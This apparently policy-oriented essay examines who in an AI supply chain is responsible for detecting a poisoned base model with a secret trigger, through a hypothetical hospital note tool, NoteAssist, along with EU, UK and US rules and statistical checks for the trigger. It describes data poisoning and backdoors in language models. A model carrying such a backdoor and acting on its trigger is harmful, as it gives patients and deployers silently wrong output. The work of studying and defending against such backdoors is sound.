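A hub such as Hugging Face distributes the producer's file to everyone else. It can scan each upload once, refuse dangerous formats, verify who controls an account and remove a bad model for all future users. It may also know which accounts downloaded the model, so it could warn them more quickly than anyone else in the chain.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) lends some support to this position. It suggests that policymakers allocating responsibility for open-source AI look at how systems are released into public use. Many models are released on a hub.

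But a hub has the file without knowing how anyone made it or will use it. It could ask every model some standard questions. Testing the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned, at ten minutes each, would take one machine about 62 years, or 1,000 machines about 23 days. That is expensive but possible. The test would catch a model that gives a false answer to one of the questions, but probably not NoteAssist's base model, because the hub wouldn't know the phrase.

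A broad duty could make matters worse. Users might read "tested by the hub" as approval for medical use, and a hub that feared liability might remove thousands of harmless models. Scanning files, checking accounts and sending warnings are more realistic duties than vouching for models' outputs.

### The deployer, who knows the use

A well-known argument in computer engineering favours giving the deployer the duty to check. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The file could be corrupted on either disk, in either computer's memory or on the network between them. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the last of these errors, so the program would still have to read the finished copy from B's disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and compare it with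 the original's. If the two differ, the program copies the file again.

Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument is that only the application at the ends of the system has enough information to check completely, so checks in the middle can't replace a check at the end.

They give a real example from MIT, where the network verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway computer to the next. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings. Every checksum between gateways had matched, much as a hash computed after poisoning will match at every later step.

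By this argument, the hospital should test NoteAssist where it will be used, whatever the producer and vendor have already done, because only the hospital has its own notes, patients and follow-up rules.

The analogy fails in three ways, however. The program could compare the copy with the original file on computer A, but the hospital has no clean copy of the base model to compare with its own. The program could also send the file again, whereas fixing a poisoned model may mean training a new one. Finally, a faulty gateway corrupts files at random, while an attacker can choose a fault that the final test is unlikely to detect.

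Saltzer and colleagues accept that checks in the middle can be useful. If a network lost one message in every 100, a file of 1,000 messages would arrive complete only about once in 23,000 attempts, so resending lost messages along the way would make sense. The producer's filters and the hub's scans do a similar job by removing the easy cases. The hospital would never find a usable model if every one it tried contained malware.

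They also call the argument a guideline, not "an absolute rule", and warn that designers have to identify the right ends. In a live phone call, two people would rather hear slightly damaged sound at once than perfect sound late. Accuracy matters more in a recorded message, because the listener can't ask the speaker to repeat it. For NoteAssist, the ends depend on the property being checked. For an intact file, they are the producer and the hospital. For safe care, they are the patient's test result and the treatment the patient receives.

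### The toolmaker, who can mark what nobody tested

The company that makes a signing tool, log or inventory didn't create the poison and usually can't find it, but it decides what the record displays. At very little cost, it could make every record list a few important properties and mark each "not tested" until somebody supplies a result, the method and the tester's name.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar gap in the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The network sent the sender a confirmation when it had delivered a message to the receiving computer. This was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the computer had acted on the message. A valid signature likewise confirms only one step, and people often need to know what happened before or after it.

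A toolmaker can fairly leave interpretation to the user. SLSA, for instance, separates evidence about a package from the policy that a consumer applies to it. But a consumer can't write a sensible policy about a gap that the record doesn't show.

A better objection is that people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. "Not tested for secret triggers" would be true of nearly every model, so it wouldn't help the vendor choose between them. But the warning could still affect how the chosen model is used. A hospital committee that saw it beside "fit for clinical use" might ask for closer supervision, or a release gate could block the model from acting without a doctor's approval.

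### The independent verifier, who has no product to sell

An outside verifier could inspect a producer's confidential data and publish only its conclusions. One report could serve hundreds of hospitals, which don't have the staff or the legal right to inspect the data themselves. Using an outside verifier would also prevent the producer from approving its own model.

Verifiers have weaknesses too. If the producer chooses and pays the verifier, a strict verifier may lose business. Verifiers who rely on the same evidence or tool can repeat one another's mistakes. A verifier who receives only the weights is no better equipped than the hospital to find a secret trigger. To add much, the verifier needs access to the training data, the trial models and the staff who made decisions.

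It also needs a standard to verify against. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, argues that the UK has no standard or certification for a trusted training dataset, and that no single British body is responsible for data integrity. His diagnosis is useful, but he overstates the problem when he writes that poisoned data can't be filtered out later. Souly and colleagues, whose 250-document result prompted his article, found that further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors.

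He is more persuasive about audits, which mostly examine a model's outputs and not its training data. A verifier could start with the producer's process: who could add data, which sources changed shortly before collection, and whether anyone tested a model trained on the final mixture. This wouldn't prove that the weights were clean, but it could give a buyer a reason to prefer one supplier to another.

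### Dividing the duty by property

None of the five can check everything, and asking all five to check "the model" would recreate the confusion that Widder and Nafus found. It makes more sense to give each party a named job:

| Party | What it should check or state |
|---|---|
| Producer | Data sources, changes to them, and the behaviour of a model trained on the final mixture |
| Hub | File format, hidden code, control of the account; warnings to people who downloaded a bad model |
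| Deployer | Performance on its own cases, limits on use, and outcomes after release |
| Toolmaker | Which important properties have no test result |
| Independent verifier | Whether the producer's confidential evidence supports its claims |

The vendor in the middle is both a deployer of the base model and the producer of NoteAssist, so it should test both.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the regulated user keeps the primary responsibility. A fault may still fall outside everybody's job, so somebody has to be answerable for it by default. The company that sells the finished product is a reasonable choice because it chose the parts, earns money from the product and can refuse to buy from a supplier who won't provide evidence.

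### What EU law requires in December 2026

Three EU laws address much of this question. The AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", who uses it. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products with digital elements. The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone.

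| Rule | Who has the duty | Record or test? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 (data) | Provider of a high-risk system | Both | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 12 (logs) | Provider of a high-risk system | Record | Same |
| AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and security) | Provider of a high-risk system | Mainly a result, which takes tests to show | Same |
| AI Act, Article 25 (supply chain) | Provider and its suppliers | Record: a written agreement | Same |
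| AI Act, Article 53 (general-purpose models) | Provider of the model | Record, including results of tests | August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | Manufacturer | Both, though the tests are flexible | December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, including makers of components | Neither: it imposes liability for harm | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from and how they prepared it. They must also examine it for bias and gaps, and ensure that it is relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. These rules clearly apply to the notes that NoteAssist's vendor used for fine-tuning. It is less clear how far they apply to the base model's original web data, which the vendor probably can't see.

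Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically while it operates. Investigators could use these logs to find out when NoteAssist produced a note, but the article doesn't require anyone to test whether the note was right.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing the hospital's problem. It requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and attacks on pre-trained components, the latter of which the Act calls model poisoning. A vendor therefore can't ignore the base model just because someone else made it. But the article doesn't prescribe a test, and no vendor could prove that a model has no secret trigger.

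Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the hospital put its own name on NoteAssist or substantially modified it, the hospital could become the provider and take on the vendor's duties.

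Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft of the Act because it could make a customer responsible for how a model had been trained while leaving the company that trained it with no obligations. They thought this would encourage customers to pretend they could comply. The final Act partly addresses this, since Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate in many such cases and Article 53 gives duties to makers of general-purpose models.

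Those duties mostly concern documents. The maker has to describe its training data, how it selected and cleaned the data, and any steps it took to detect unsuitable sources, though describing a step is easier than showing that it works. It must also give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of open models are exempt from much of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", in which case another article also requires them to test it against attacks. According to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the chapter on these models has applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines applied only from the Act's general start date a year later.

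### The 2026 delay and its exceptions

The high-risk rules were also due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers Articles 10, 12, 15 and 25.

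A provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Act sets a separate deadline in 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals.

The amendment also lets the European Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it will matter whether "equal protection" includes a check for poisoned models, which a general rule about software security might not require.

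MedTech Europe (2026), which represents medical technology companies, had asked for a single route through the existing medical device rules and objected to parallel obligations. Lawmakers kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply.

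### Components and compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free and open-source ones, so that these don't compromise the product's security. They must also keep a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level components, and test the product's security regularly. For due diligence, the Act's introductory notes suggest looking for a supplier's conformity mark, checking that the component receives updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running further security tests.

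Only the last of those would have much chance of revealing an unknown backdoor, since a database can't list a fault that nobody has found. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. They don't cover medical devices, which have their own rules, so they might not apply to NoteAssist.

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date.

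This puts Calabresi's idea into practice without prescribing a particular check. A vendor that may have to pay for a poisoned component has a reason to look for the cheapest way to avoid one. On Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that the difficulty of assigning blame among many contributors had already prompted arguments for strict liability, or liability without fault.

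Records also matter in court. A judge can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A judge can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Lawmakers have delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, so injured patients will have to wait longer before they can use a breach of those rules to support a presumption of defect.

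The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects, but the volunteer who wrote it can't. The vendor may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time, although countries can restrict this defence. Lawyers could argue about whether it covers a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the possibility of backdoors is well known but finding a particular one may have been impossible.

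### Guidance in the UK and the United States

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but more specific than much of the EU legislation. It tells developers to publish hashes of model components and to record where and when they collected public training data. The code justifies the second rule on the grounds that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The record then lets a developer check whether a reported attack reached its dataset.

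Under the code, organisations that plan to use a released model should also re-run evaluations on it instead of relying on the supplier's results. If they choose a poorly documented model, they should assess the risk and justify the choice in writing. This addresses part of Sackley's complaint, but the code still doesn't define or certify a trusted dataset.

In the United States, NIST's 2024 guide to secure development of generative AI advises developers to analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training or fine-tuning a model on it. The joint guidance from NSA and its partners recommends that curators and consumers of data verify it before use. Neither is binding on companies in general.

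American law is stricter about records for medical devices. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must give a software bill of materials to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves the devices. Like other inventories, this list would help with NoteAssist only after somebody had discovered the poisoning.

### The hospital and the poisoned base model

NoteAssist's legal position depends partly on what the vendor says it is for. If NoteAssist suggests follow-up care, it may well be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that such devices also fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Those rules would apply from August 2028. If the vendor sold it only for typing up notes, it might be neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, but the Cyber Resilience Act could apply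 from December 2027.

Suppose the vendor puts NoteAssist on the market in January 2027 and a patient's cancer gets worse because the follow-up came late. The patient could claim against the vendor under the new liability rules. If volunteers had released the base model without a commercial purpose, they would be exempt. A company that released it as part of its business might share the liability as the maker of a defective component. The hospital could still face a negligence claim under national law, even though it isn't the manufacturer.

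The patient would rather have had the follow-up. The producer had the best chance of keeping the poisoned pages out, although its filters might have missed them. If the producer had recorded the source and date of each page, as the British code advises, it could at least have confirmed the problem once someone reported it. The hub could then have warned the vendor and everyone else who had downloaded the model. An independent verifier might have noticed that the producer had never tested a model trained on the final mixture. A "not tested" label might have led the hospital's committee to ask about the missing test too.

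Besides repeating standard medical exams, the vendor could run NoteAssist on 10,000 old notes for which doctors had already recorded the right follow-up. If the trigger phrase appears in one note in 2,000, the sample would contain about five notes with the phrase, and the chance of it containing none would be only about 0.7%. This test would miss a phrase that never appears in real notes, but such a phrase would do no harm until somebody put it into a note.

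Five failures could still go unnoticed. If NoteAssist normally misses 2% of follow-ups, the test would produce about 200 ordinary failures, and five more would hardly change the total. The vendor would have to look for words that the failures had in common. If NoteAssist failed on all five notes containing one phrase, the probability of that happening by chance would be:

0.02⁵ ≈ 3 in a billion

Even a search through a million phrases would rarely produce such a pattern by luck, but it could produce false leads in other ways, such as when one clinic uses unusual wording and NoteAssist handles all its notes badly. A person would need to test the phrase separately by adding it to notes that NoteAssist normally gets right and removing it from those it gets wrong.

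More simply, the hospital could check every day whether each patient with an abnormal result has a follow-up appointment, and alert a nurse when one doesn't. Its laboratory system already lists abnormal results, and its booking system lists appointments. Saltzer and colleagues give a similar example from banking, where routine audits catch both withdrawals from the wrong account and errors deep in the computer system.

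This check requires no knowledge of the base model, its training data or the trigger. It works only because the hospital can tell from its own records whether the follow-up happened, so subtly wrong advice would be harder to catch this way. The check wouldn't identify the poison, but it would alert the nurse to a missed appointment, whether the cause was a backdoor, an ordinary model error or a doctor who forgot.
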